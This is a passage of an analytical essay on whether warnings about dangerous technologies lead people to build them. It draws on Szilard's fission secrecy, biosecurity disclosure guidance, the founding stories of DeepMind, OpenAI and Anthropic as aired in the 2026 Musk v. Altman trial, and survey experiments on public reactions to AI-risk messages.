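We can't tell from either case how often warnings lead people to build a weapon, because a programme started in response to a warning leaves laboratories and letters behind, while an official's decision not to pursue the weapon probably leaves no trace. Grace lists nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons among technologies that countries have pursued much less than they could, out of concern about safety or ethics, although she adds that these weapons may not be useful. She also mentions early genetic engineering,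 where the researchers themselves organised a moratorium and then prohibited certain experiments, which they could hardly have done without discussing the danger.

### How physicists stopped publishing

The best-known attempt at silence began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But at the end of 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered that neutrons split uranium atoms, and published the result in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible if each splitting atom released enough new neutrons to split others.

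Szilard, by then in New York, asked the few groups likely to find the answer to keep it to themselves. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University, reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. His team published in March and April 1939, and the Americans then released their own papers.

Two scientists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, read the April paper and within days wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a new explosive. They said that the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage over the others. By the autumn the army had taken charge of uranium research.

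Joliot-Curie's refusal is close to the unilateralist's curse, since the group that saw least harm in publishing decided for everyone. It may not have changed much, though, because German chemists had discovered fission and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves.

A second attempt in 1940 went better. Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement, and the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to which American journals sent papers on uranium before printing them. Early on, an important American result was still published, in June 1940, and British physicists protested. But most authors cooperated, partly because the journals recorded when each paper had arrived, so nobody lost credit for a discovery. Several of the withheld papers came out in 1946.

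The committee kept at least two useful things from Germany. One was a suggestion by Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, about a second possible route to a bomb, but a German physicist had a similar idea within months. The other was Fermi's measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it might have concluded the same with better graphite.

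By 1940 the German army knew that a bomb might be possible and had people working on it. The physicists could only hope to keep technical details from them, which in Bostrom's terms means preventing a data hazard. Their success is good evidence for withholding technical results, but little evidence for or against keeping quiet about a technology's importance. Their attempt at secrecy in 1939, when they might still have limited attention to the subject, failed.

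### What Flyorov noticed

The silence also alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, to the existence of a secret. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without any neutrons hitting it. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and he saw that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

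Stalin's government ordered work on uranium to resume that September. It's unclear how much the letter contributed, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in the autumn of 1941. Flyorov's inference was still correct, and he made it without stolen documents.

He could do so because physicists had published so openly on fission. Nearly a hundred papers had appeared in the year after its discovery, so he expected to find more. Suppose he had put the chance of a secret American programme at 10%. If there was one, there was a 90% chance that papers on fission would stop appearing. If there wasn't, there was still a 10% chance that they would stop because physicists had left to work on radar. Finding no papers should then have raised his estimate to 50%. But if nobody had ever published on fission, he would have expected to find no papers either way, and his estimate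 would have stayed at 10%.

Silence therefore reveals most when a busy field suddenly stops publishing and its best-known names disappear from the journals together. Even then, only an expert is likely to notice. No official in Moscow would have noticed that the papers had stopped, but Flyorov did because he had been waiting for replies to his own.

The American physicists could have made their silence less conspicuous by publishing some harmless papers on the subject, though this would have taken up their time. Grace suggests adapting the 1940 scheme to AI. A journal would check results, announce only that it had published them, and record who was first. This would protect the authors' credit, but the announcements would let a rival count how many results researchers were hiding.

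People had written about AGI for decades before anyone thought of keeping quiet about it, so any silence now would come late. A silence about research would be a stronger signal than a silence about warnings. Rival researchers would probably notice if a leading laboratory stopped publishing on one subject, but if fewer essays appeared about the end of the world, most readers would assume the writers had lost interest.

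### The letter to Roosevelt

While Szilard was trying to keep fission research out of the journals, he was also warning the US government about it. He drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The letter said that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and it cited signs of German interest, such as a halt to uranium sales from mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. An adviser delivered it in October.

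Roosevelt appointed a committee, which had $6,000 to spend in its first year. Work moved slowly until 1941, when a British report argued that a bomb was feasible. The full Manhattan Project began in 1942. The letter helped start the American programme, but the British physicists had done their work without it, so the United States would probably have begun a little later anyway.

The Americans built the bomb largely because they feared a German one. They didn't know that the German army had given up on building one in time for the war, and they kept working on theirs after Germany surrendered in May 1945. That summer Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender. Einstein later called signing the 1939 letter to Roosevelt a great mistake, but added that he had feared the Germans would succeed in building a bomb.

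A private warning can avoid some of the hazards of a public one. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, who wrote a guide to information hazards in biology, note that telling one key researcher about an idea sometimes brings nearly all the benefit, with little risk that a bad actor hears. Szilard told one president, and Germany learned nothing from it. But that president could also build the weapon, and Szilard wanted him to. His letter made the argument that Karnofsky would later call the competition frame. People who call for an AGI Manhattan Project today make the same argument. Someone who hopes to prevent a race could send a government a very similar letter and unintentionally persuade it to build AGI.

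Bostrom argues for being wary of such projects even when the rival is real, because information about new weapons leaks, and a country that invents them faster may only speed up development on both sides. He writes that if a country is already far superior in conventional weapons, rushing to build a fission bomb long before its enemies could build one might be counterproductive. The United States couldn't have been confident in 1939 that it was in that position. By 1949, though, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, with the help of information stolen from the Manhattan Project.

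### What biologists recommend

Biologists face a version of Szilard's choice whenever they discover something that could help both a doctor and a poisoner. Lewis and colleagues recommend that biologists try to predict hazardous results before doing the work, ask how much the information would help good and bad actors, and then disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. They reject the idea that biologists should simply pick a point between openness and secrecy.

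They offer several rules for judging how hazardous a piece of information is:

- It matters more if it adds a lot to what is already widely available.
- If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest to discover is the most dangerous to reveal.
- Information is especially hazardous when it can replace something else that a bad actor lacks, such as money or equipment.
- The hazard can grow as techniques get cheaper.
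- Uncertainty usually calls for caution, because underestimating a hazard costs more than overestimating it.

Secrecy meant as a precaution can prolong a false alarm. In 2013 researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins didn't work against it. They withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which also limited how many groups could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that existing antitoxins did work.

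In another case, Australian researchers trying to control mice accidentally made a mouse virus that could kill vaccinated animals. They published the result in 2001. Some people thought they should have kept it secret because of what it implied about smallpox, while others thought publishing was useful because it prompted work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues think the toxin case favours at least limited disclosure, but that disclosure in the virus case needs a much stronger justification because the worst outcome would threaten civilization.

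They also look for options between publishing everything and hiding it. For example, a journal could check who is asking for sensitive data, or a researcher could publish a discovery without pointing out how someone might misuse it. A biosecurity expert interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* similarly says that people have to talk about the threats to get money for defence, but should avoid recipes and very specific ideas.

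That advice would permit most AGI warnings, which contain no recipe. The rule about supplying what a bad actor lacks is stricter, since a rich government may lack only the belief that AGI is worth building.

The advice to favour good actors is harder to apply to AGI than to biology, where it is usually clear who is defending and who is attacking. An AGI company may do both, and each company thinks of itself as the good actor.

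### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

Roosevelt's committee and Ishii are better comparisons for AGI than al-Qaeda because they had a state's resources. A warning about AGI doesn't matter much if it inspires a group with only $4,000.

AI differs greatly from earlier weapons in its commercial value. Nobody sells biological weapons to the public, so a government that loses interest in them can stop without giving up any income. AI systems earn money long before they amount to AGI, and that attracts builders whether or not anyone gives a warning. A company that said nothing about what its systems could do would also lose customers and investors, whereas a physicist who held back a paper in 1940 lost only a little prestige and could recover it later.

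Even so, a valuable idea can go unused for years if nobody pays attention to it. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming saw the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. A warning about AGI could therefore have made more difference before there were products to sell.

Szilard also needed fewer people to agree. A handful of laboratories and journals controlled the important results, and most of the scientists involved feared the same enemy. Even so, one refusal in Paris defeated his effort in 1939. Companies in rival countries now compete to build AGI, and they have no common enemy to motivate secrecy.

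The largest difference between AGI and these earlier weapons is that AGI may endanger whoever builds it. The diplomats in Geneva, Cohen with his package of sugar and Einstein in his letter all described a weapon that would hurt somebody else, so these cases don't show how people react to a warning that their own project could hurt them.

In 1942 some Manhattan Project physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it wouldn't and continued their work, but nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for AGI.

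The other is the Japanese campaign of 1942. After the weapons killed so many of Japan's own troops, the programme looked for a way to use them that would keep its troops safe. The builders changed the design because the weapons endangered their own side, and they could do so because the army survived its accident.

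## Whether warnings brought builders into the field

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic knew the argument that AGI might kill the people who build it, and several of them made that argument themselves, but they still set out to build AGI. Their companies are the strongest evidence that warning people about AGI can lead some of them to build it.

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* (2023), a LessWrong post, cites this remark as its first piece of evidence that warnings speed up AI. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* also quotes Altman, who claimed that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find money when hardly anyone respectable took the subject seriously, and "was critical in the decision to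 start OpenAI". Altman joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

Altman had an interest in saying this, because a critic who helped cause the race is easier to dismiss. Yudkowsky was one of his best-known critics, and that same year he called for governments to shut down the large computer farms that companies like OpenAI depend on. Émile Torres, the philosopher who wrote the Salon article, thinks Altman was partly trolling but not wrong. Altman knows firsthand why he started OpenAI, but he had no firsthand knowledge of how DeepMind got its money.

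### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the explicit goal of creating AGI. Torres traces its connection with Yudkowsky as follows:

1. In 2001 Yudkowsky created SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI begins to redesign itself. Legg contributed to it.
2. In 2006 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promises and perils of AGI, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel.
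3. In 2010 Hassabis and Legg both spoke there. Hassabis followed Thiel back to his mansion afterwards and asked him for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million.
4. In 2011 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested too. Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced him that AGI could threaten humanity's existence.

Torres concludes that without the summit, DeepMind might not have got started, or at least not when it did. According to a 2023 *New York Times* article that Salon quotes, Yudkowsky and his writings also played a key role in the creation of both DeepMind and OpenAI.

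The contact is well documented, but much of what these people told each other wasn't a warning. The description of the SL4 mailing list included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity" among its topics, so Legg was reading an invitation to build AGI as well as whatever he read about its dangers. He may also have joined the list because he was already interested in AGI. He gave his own best-known warning, that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century", in 2011, a year after he helped start DeepMind.

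Thiel is a poor example of someone who became interested in AGI because of a warning. He already knew about the subject by 2010, having co-founded the summit four years earlier. The summit helped DeepMind by bringing a founder who needed money to the same event as an investor. A book about the dangers of AGI wouldn't have done that, and people can warn the world without inviting AGI researchers and billionaires to the same event.

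Tallinn is a much better example of the attention hazard. Warnings convinced him that AGI was dangerous, and he then invested in a company that was trying to build it. He may still have been worried about the danger, since an early shareholder can hope to influence what a company does. In 2014 he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned against the race to build AGI.

### OpenAI

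On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that a LessWrong member compiled from court documents and OpenAI's own releases. Altman's reasoning was short:

1. It was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI.
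2. If AI was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".
3. So perhaps Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI".

Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The next month, Altman proposed a laboratory to create the first general AI and treat safety as a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to everything.

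Karnofsky's friend took in the power of AI and missed the danger, but Altman saw both. The same year, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He reasoned much as the cadets and staff at West Point had, and the key step was his belief that nobody could stop AI. In Grace's game, someone who is sure that a rival will build has a reason to build too, even when the danger is high. When people explain the danger without saying whether anyone can prevent it, they leave listeners to decide that for themselves, as Altman did.

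It's less clear which warnings he and Musk had heard. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* writes that both men read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. This is only a forum comment, but it fits their public statements at the time. If it is right, they had read a whole book about losing control of AI, so what they did can't be explained by a failure to convey the harder half of the message.

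The emails also show that the founders put building before warning. They had discussed a public letter calling for regulation, and Altman suggested holding it back until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it. In an email that OpenAI later published, he also said he planned to have the bylaws require board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

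In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI launched, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly might make the world less safe, and linked to an essay on the subject. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered in under an hour. He accepted that an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could exploit open research if AI suddenly began to improve very fast. He proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI, but keep sharing its research for the time being because that helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". The warning may have affected what OpenAI planned to publish, but neither man took it as a reason to stop building AI.

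### What the 2026 trial added

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. It made more documents public, and witnesses testified about why OpenAI exists.

In a November 2015 email, published in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Musk explained why he would give OpenAI his time even if SpaceX and Tesla got less of it. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "action should follow belief". The email was private and written years before the lawsuit, and it connects the warning to the decision to build more directly than anything Altman wrote. In April 2016, Musk asked Nvidia's chief executive for an early supercomputer and described OpenAI's goal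 as safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

Musk gave a different cause in court. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that he told the jury OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia, and Musk thought he wasn't taking the risks seriously.

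It is fairly well established that the two men quarrelled. A *New York Times* account, which a reader quotes under *OpenAI Email Archives*, describes party guests gathering to listen. The claim that the quarrel led to OpenAI rests on Musk's word, in a case where he wanted to appear as the one founder who cared about humanity. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told". Accounts also differ on the date, with Musk's testimony putting the conversation in 2015 and his biographer Walter Isaacson putting the fight in 2013. If Isaacson is right, Musk was arguing about the danger before *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, so the book can't have been what first alarmed him.

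If Musk's account is true, he finally decided to enter the field because another builder, Larry Page, was indifferent to the danger. But Musk would hardly have minded if he hadn't already believed that AI was dangerous, so the earlier warnings still played a part.

OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Altman testified the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Musk said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google because Google then had all the money, computers and talent. Though they agreed about very little in court, both men explained the founding of OpenAI by their distrust of someone else who might control AGI. This is Karnofsky's competition frame, and both men also feared extinction.

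The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, so the court didn't decide whose account was right (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They have said they wanted a company more focused on safety, and that people who study the safety of advanced AI need to work with the most capable systems. A safety-minded company that accepts the second reason has to build such systems or get them from another developer.

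Amodei's concern predates the company. He told 80,000 Hours that he could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity, and that people should take the possibility seriously, at least as a tail risk. He also led a safety team at OpenAI. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup* reports that he helped give an intern a trophy of a golden donkey's backside after Musk called the intern a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety. Ambition could also have motivated Amodei, and a company that says it builds AI for safety will find it easier to recruit people who worry about AI.

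Some of Anthropic's first funding also came from people worried about AI. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, and put in $25 million himself, according to Salon. So the warnings contributed to Anthropic in at least two ways, by persuading an investor and by helping bring about OpenAI, where Anthropic's founders had worked together.

Musk's AI company, xAI, is a later example. Early in 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and four months later he announced a competitor. The judge in the OpenAI case remarked that "despite these risks" Musk was creating a company in exactly the same space.

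### The claim that warnings and capabilities feed each other

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2023 that the ideas of AGI doom and of a race towards AGI are to some extent symbiotic. People who think that AGI will be enormously powerful, that somebody is bound to build it, and that they are among the careful ones will feel drawn to the front of the race. Each new system the race produces then gives more people a reason to worry.

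*The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* develops this into a claim about feedback: talk of doom accelerates AI capabilities, and capabilities spread the talk of doom. The title refers to a parasite that cycles between cats and their prey, and to an earlier essay on how opposing sides of a controversy help to spread it. The post offers seven pieces of evidence:

- Altman credits Yudkowsky with accelerating AGI.
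- Technical people who hear about doom may decide that AI is fascinating, a race or inevitable, and go to work on it.
- Funders and executives may decide that it is a huge opportunity, or inevitable, and pay for it.
- Progress in capabilities makes warnings more relevant.
- People who fear doom tell each other to follow and discuss the latest advances.
- Warnings and capabilities gain status together. Yudkowsky had been writing for many years, but his *Time* article and TED talk came only after large advances in AI.
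- Ideas spread through conflict, and the two camps serve each other as opponents.

Only Altman's post reports that a warning caused someone to build AI. The points about engineers and funders describe what such people might decide, but give no examples. Most of the other points are about how progress helps warnings, or how both sides get attention. The poster acknowledged this, and was confident that the facts supported the claim but doubted that they were enough to make it a true or useful way of understanding the world. The poster also noted that warnings could feed the race whether or not they are correct.

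Both halves of a feedback loop have to be strong for the loop to matter. Suppose that each unit of AI progress generates half a unit of new warnings, and that each unit of warnings generates *a* units of further progress. Following the effects round the loop again and again multiplies any initial progress by

1 / (1 − 0.5 × *a*)

The loop adds about 1% to progress if *a* is 0.02 and doubles progress if *a* is 1. The only evidence about *a* comes from the founding stories, because good evidence that ChatGPT made people worry about AI doesn't help estimate it.

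One commenter thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's newest venture had made coordination harder, and that OpenAI had probably sped up capabilities, but asked whether there were any other examples on that scale. Nobody in the discussion gave one.

### What would have happened anyway

Torres goes further than Altman and argues that there probably wouldn't be an AGI race at all without the people who warned of doom. The founding stories alone can't establish this, because it is a claim about what would have happened without the warnings. Another commenter compared Torres's argument to blaming the bombing of Hiroshima on the letter to Roosevelt without considering how the war might have gone otherwise.

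The strongest reason to doubt Torres is that AI became valuable for reasons unrelated to doom. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large technology companies began to compete for the few people who knew how to build such networks. Google hired Sutskever, one of the network's three creators, and bought DeepMind in 2014. Sutskever left for OpenAI at the end of 2015.

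The OpenAI founders' emails indicate how much money was already in the field. In a February 2016 email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman listed what competitors were paying. Facebook had made one researcher a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year and was paying another researcher $800,000. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman wanted to hire, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Companies don't usually pay such salaries because of a philosopher's warnings. Before OpenAI's launch, Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

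But most of that money went to AI that could label photographs or improve a search engine. A company can profit from neural networks for years without trying to build AGI, and DeepMind was unusual in aiming for it. One reader of the emails thinks DeepMind had no real competition before OpenAI, and that Musk "dramatically" heated up the race by supporting a rival. If so, Google's spending would have produced much progress even without the warnings, but perhaps with less urgency and less interest in general systems.

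One participant in the discussion of the emails thinks Musk would probably have built an AI laboratory even without the warnings. In this participant's view, people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it much better than anyone else, so without the story about Page, Musk would probably have found some other fault with his competitors. If that is right, the participant adds, we should expect such people to make surprisingly little sincere effort to explore joining somebody else's project and improving it. Another participant replies that events could easily have gone differently, and that slightly clearer thinking between Musk and Page might have prevented the harm.

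The disagreement matters because OpenAI might not have got far without Musk. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that he recruited Sutskever and that only he could get Microsoft's chief executive to take a call. He had good reason to exaggerate, but the exhibits show Nvidia's chief executive promising OpenAI one of his first new supercomputers at Musk's request.

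The interchangeability argument doesn't completely rule out that warnings brought builders into the field. Someone who wants to do the most important thing still has to decide what that is, and being told that AI will determine the fate of humanity could lead them to choose AI. This is how Bostrom's search argument works.

Even the people involved misjudged how much OpenAI mattered. In January 2018, less than five years before it released ChatGPT, Musk wrote that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for him at Tesla, agreed that it couldn't seriously compete as it was. He added that by publishing its research it might be making things worse, since Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a larger scale.

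Another email in the case, quoted by Willison (2026), allows a rough guess at how far ahead OpenAI was. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability (a rival company) or somebody else did. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in 2020, so Altman thought others might be about two years behind. The gap might have been wider without OpenAI, because rivals could see that GPT-3 worked. On the other hand, OpenAI had built GPT-3 on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017.

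Suppose OpenAI brought such models forward by two years, and there is a 40% chance that its founders would never have started it without the warnings. On average, the warnings then brought the models forward by just under ten months. If the chance is 10%, the average falls to about two and a half months. Nobody knows the right percentage, and reasonable people could choose figures further apart than 10% and 40%.

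### More money, earlier dates and more careful builders

A warning that leads people to found an AI company can bring more money into the field, make powerful AI arrive sooner, and shift the work to people who care more about safety. People who argue about these cases often fail to distinguish these effects.

The money directly from worried people was small by later standards. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, about 0.3% of the $13 billion that Salon says Microsoft had since invested. The $124 million in Anthropic's first large round is about 3% of the first $4 billion Amazon invested. These percentages understate the importance of the early money, because companies need it to get started. Microsoft's investment depended on OpenAI having been founded, although Microsoft might otherwise have spent the $13 billion on AI in some other way.

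More money doesn't necessarily bring AGI sooner. OpenAI hired Sutskever away from Google, which didn't increase the number of brilliant researchers in the world. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his whole team massive counteroffers, and he proposed paying everyone another $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Much of that money just made AI researchers richer. It could still hasten AI in the long run by drawing clever students into the field, and the rivalry made people hurry. Two months later Musk told Brockman to pay whatever it took, or DeepMind would "whip" them. By the end of 2016 Musk thought that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because people felt less urgency.

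The best defence of the warnings is that somebody was going to build AGI, and it's better if the builders are afraid of it. OpenAI's founders planned for danger. Apart from the rule about board approval, Altman proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. A founder who had never heard of the problem wouldn't have thought of this or had any reason to employ a safety team.

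But founders who think AGI will be decisive also find it hard to trust each other with it. OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the company's proposed structure would let him become a dictator if he chose, and they told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk left and later started xAI, and Amodei and his colleagues left and started Anthropic. People who distrust their boss have a stronger reason to start a rival company if they believe the boss could end up ruling the world. So the concern that made these builders more careful also increased their number, and in most of the race models, having more builders makes disaster more likely.

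Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on whether the added caution reduced the risk more than the lost preparation time increased it. If each lost year of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, a company that brings AGI forward by two years does good only if its own caution lowers the chance by more than 2 points. It also has to be more cautious than whoever would have led otherwise. Musk thought that would have been Page, but it might as easily have been Hassabis and Legg, and Legg was already calling AGI the greatest risk of the century.

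### Why the founding stories can't give an average

These cases show that somebody can understand a warning about AGI and respond by building it, but not how often this happens. People who write about the origins of the AI race start with the companies that succeeded and look back for influences, so they won't come across a rich man who read *Superintelligence* and did nothing, or a talented student who turned down a job at Google because of the book.

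To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know what similar people did without the warning. If five of 1,000 rich or technically gifted people who took the warnings seriously started AGI companies, and none of 1,000 similar people who never heard them did, the warnings produced five founders. If four people in the second group did, the warnings produced one. In either case, all five founders in the first group could honestly say that a warning had first got them interested, so a researcher couldn't tell from their stories which case was true.

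DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also aren't independent cases. They grew out of one another, so they are closer to one case than to three. Yudkowsky influenced Tallinn, who funded both DeepMind and Anthropic. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they were afraid of Google, which owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If Hassabis had failed to raise money in 2010, OpenAI and Anthropic might not exist in anything like their present form.

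Their founders also heard different sorts of warning. A mailing list for people who want to hasten the Singularity, a conference with investors in the audience and a long philosophical book are likely to attract different people and affect them differently. Averaging their effects wouldn't help predict the effect of a newspaper article.

An average can also depend almost entirely on one person. Suppose warnings reached 10,000 people, and one of them founded a company that brought AGI a year closer while the rest had no effect on when it arrives. The average effect is less than an hour per listener, which makes a year's change sound harmless. If the founder would have started the company without the warnings, the average is zero.

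## How governments and the public respond

Experiments that warn a random half of a sample about AGI can show how a typical member of the public responds, which the founding stories can't. Researchers can't run such experiments on national leaders, so the only evidence of how governments respond is documents, speeches and the order of events.

The public and officials also matter for different reasons. A citizen who decides AGI is a prize can't build it, but can vote for a politician who promises to win it. An official may control enough money to start a programme. Karnofsky worried mostly about officials, so reassuring evidence about the public doesn't address his main concern.

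### An early experiment on the arms race

In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults, and they published the results in January 2019. Every respondent read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. About a quarter read nothing else. The others also read one of three messages, which appear in full in GovAI's *Appendix B* (GovAI is a research centre that studies how to govern AI):

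- Nationalism: the government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked official memo compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- War risk: the two countries might deploy military AI that they couldn't control, with catastrophic accidents. Elon Musk called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- Common humanity: the same passage about accidents, followed by Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and his hope that good management could make it a force for good.

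Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. They also asked whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further message | 49% | 14% | 49% |
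| Nationalism | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 27% fall in agreement with military investment, although agreement fell only from 49% to 46%. The 27% seems to be a relative fall in the average answer. If strong agreement counts as 2 and strong disagreement as −2, the average was about 0.6 without a message and 0.4 with this one. GovAI's *Executive summary* describes the decrease as slight.

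Some of this difference may be luck. A rough calculation from the published tables suggests that a difference this large would appear by chance in one or two comparisons out of a hundred. But the experiment included six comparisons, so the chance that at least one would show a difference this large by luck is nearer 8%.

The war-risk and common-humanity messages differ only in their quotations. The first quotes Musk saying that competition between nations could start a war, and the second quotes Hawking saying that AI might be a disaster or a blessing. People who read the Musk quotation became slightly less keen on an arms race, but those who read the Hawking quotation did not. A warning may work better if it explains why racing is dangerous, or Americans in 2018 may have listened to Musk more than to Hawking.

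The nationalist message didn't make people more eager to invest, which is some evidence against the fear that talk of a race makes voters want to join one. But everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had already read that a race was beginning, so the experiment couldn't have detected whether that sentence made people want to win. The questions were also about military AI, and few respondents would have been thinking of AGI.

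Ordinary people's agreement with one policy was almost unrelated to their agreement with the other (correlation −0.05), even though Karnofsky's caution and competition frames conflict for a strategist.

### Later experiments on fear and action

More recent experiments leave little doubt that warnings can alarm people. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, on how people react to news about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), their main result was that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about current harms.

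A talk can have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and conversation at Harvard about whether AI might destroy humanity. Before the event, the median audience member put the risk from advanced AI at 50% if nobody impeded its development. Afterwards the median was 70%, and 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. The survey had no comparison group, though, and the audience wasn't typical of the public, since they had chosen to attend and their median estimate was already 50%.

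The kind of argument also matters. The research group AI Impacts showed about 500 people arguments for AI risk and asked them before and after how likely they thought a catastrophe was. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that estimates rose most after arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. If ministers resemble these respondents, a letter from eminent scientists would do less to persuade them to fund AGI than one might fear, though ministers have more reason to care what such scientists think.

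It's less clear that frightened people do anything. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make people likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 and used a method called maximum difference scaling:

1. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.
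2. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling.
3. Each respondent did this 15 times, and so saw each message about three times on average.
4. The researchers combined the choices into a score for each message and averaged the scores by theme.

Jobs was the top theme overall, the theme of children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was worst or second-worst in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with harms people already worry about and use that concern to win rules, such as mandatory safety tests, that would also guard against catastrophe.

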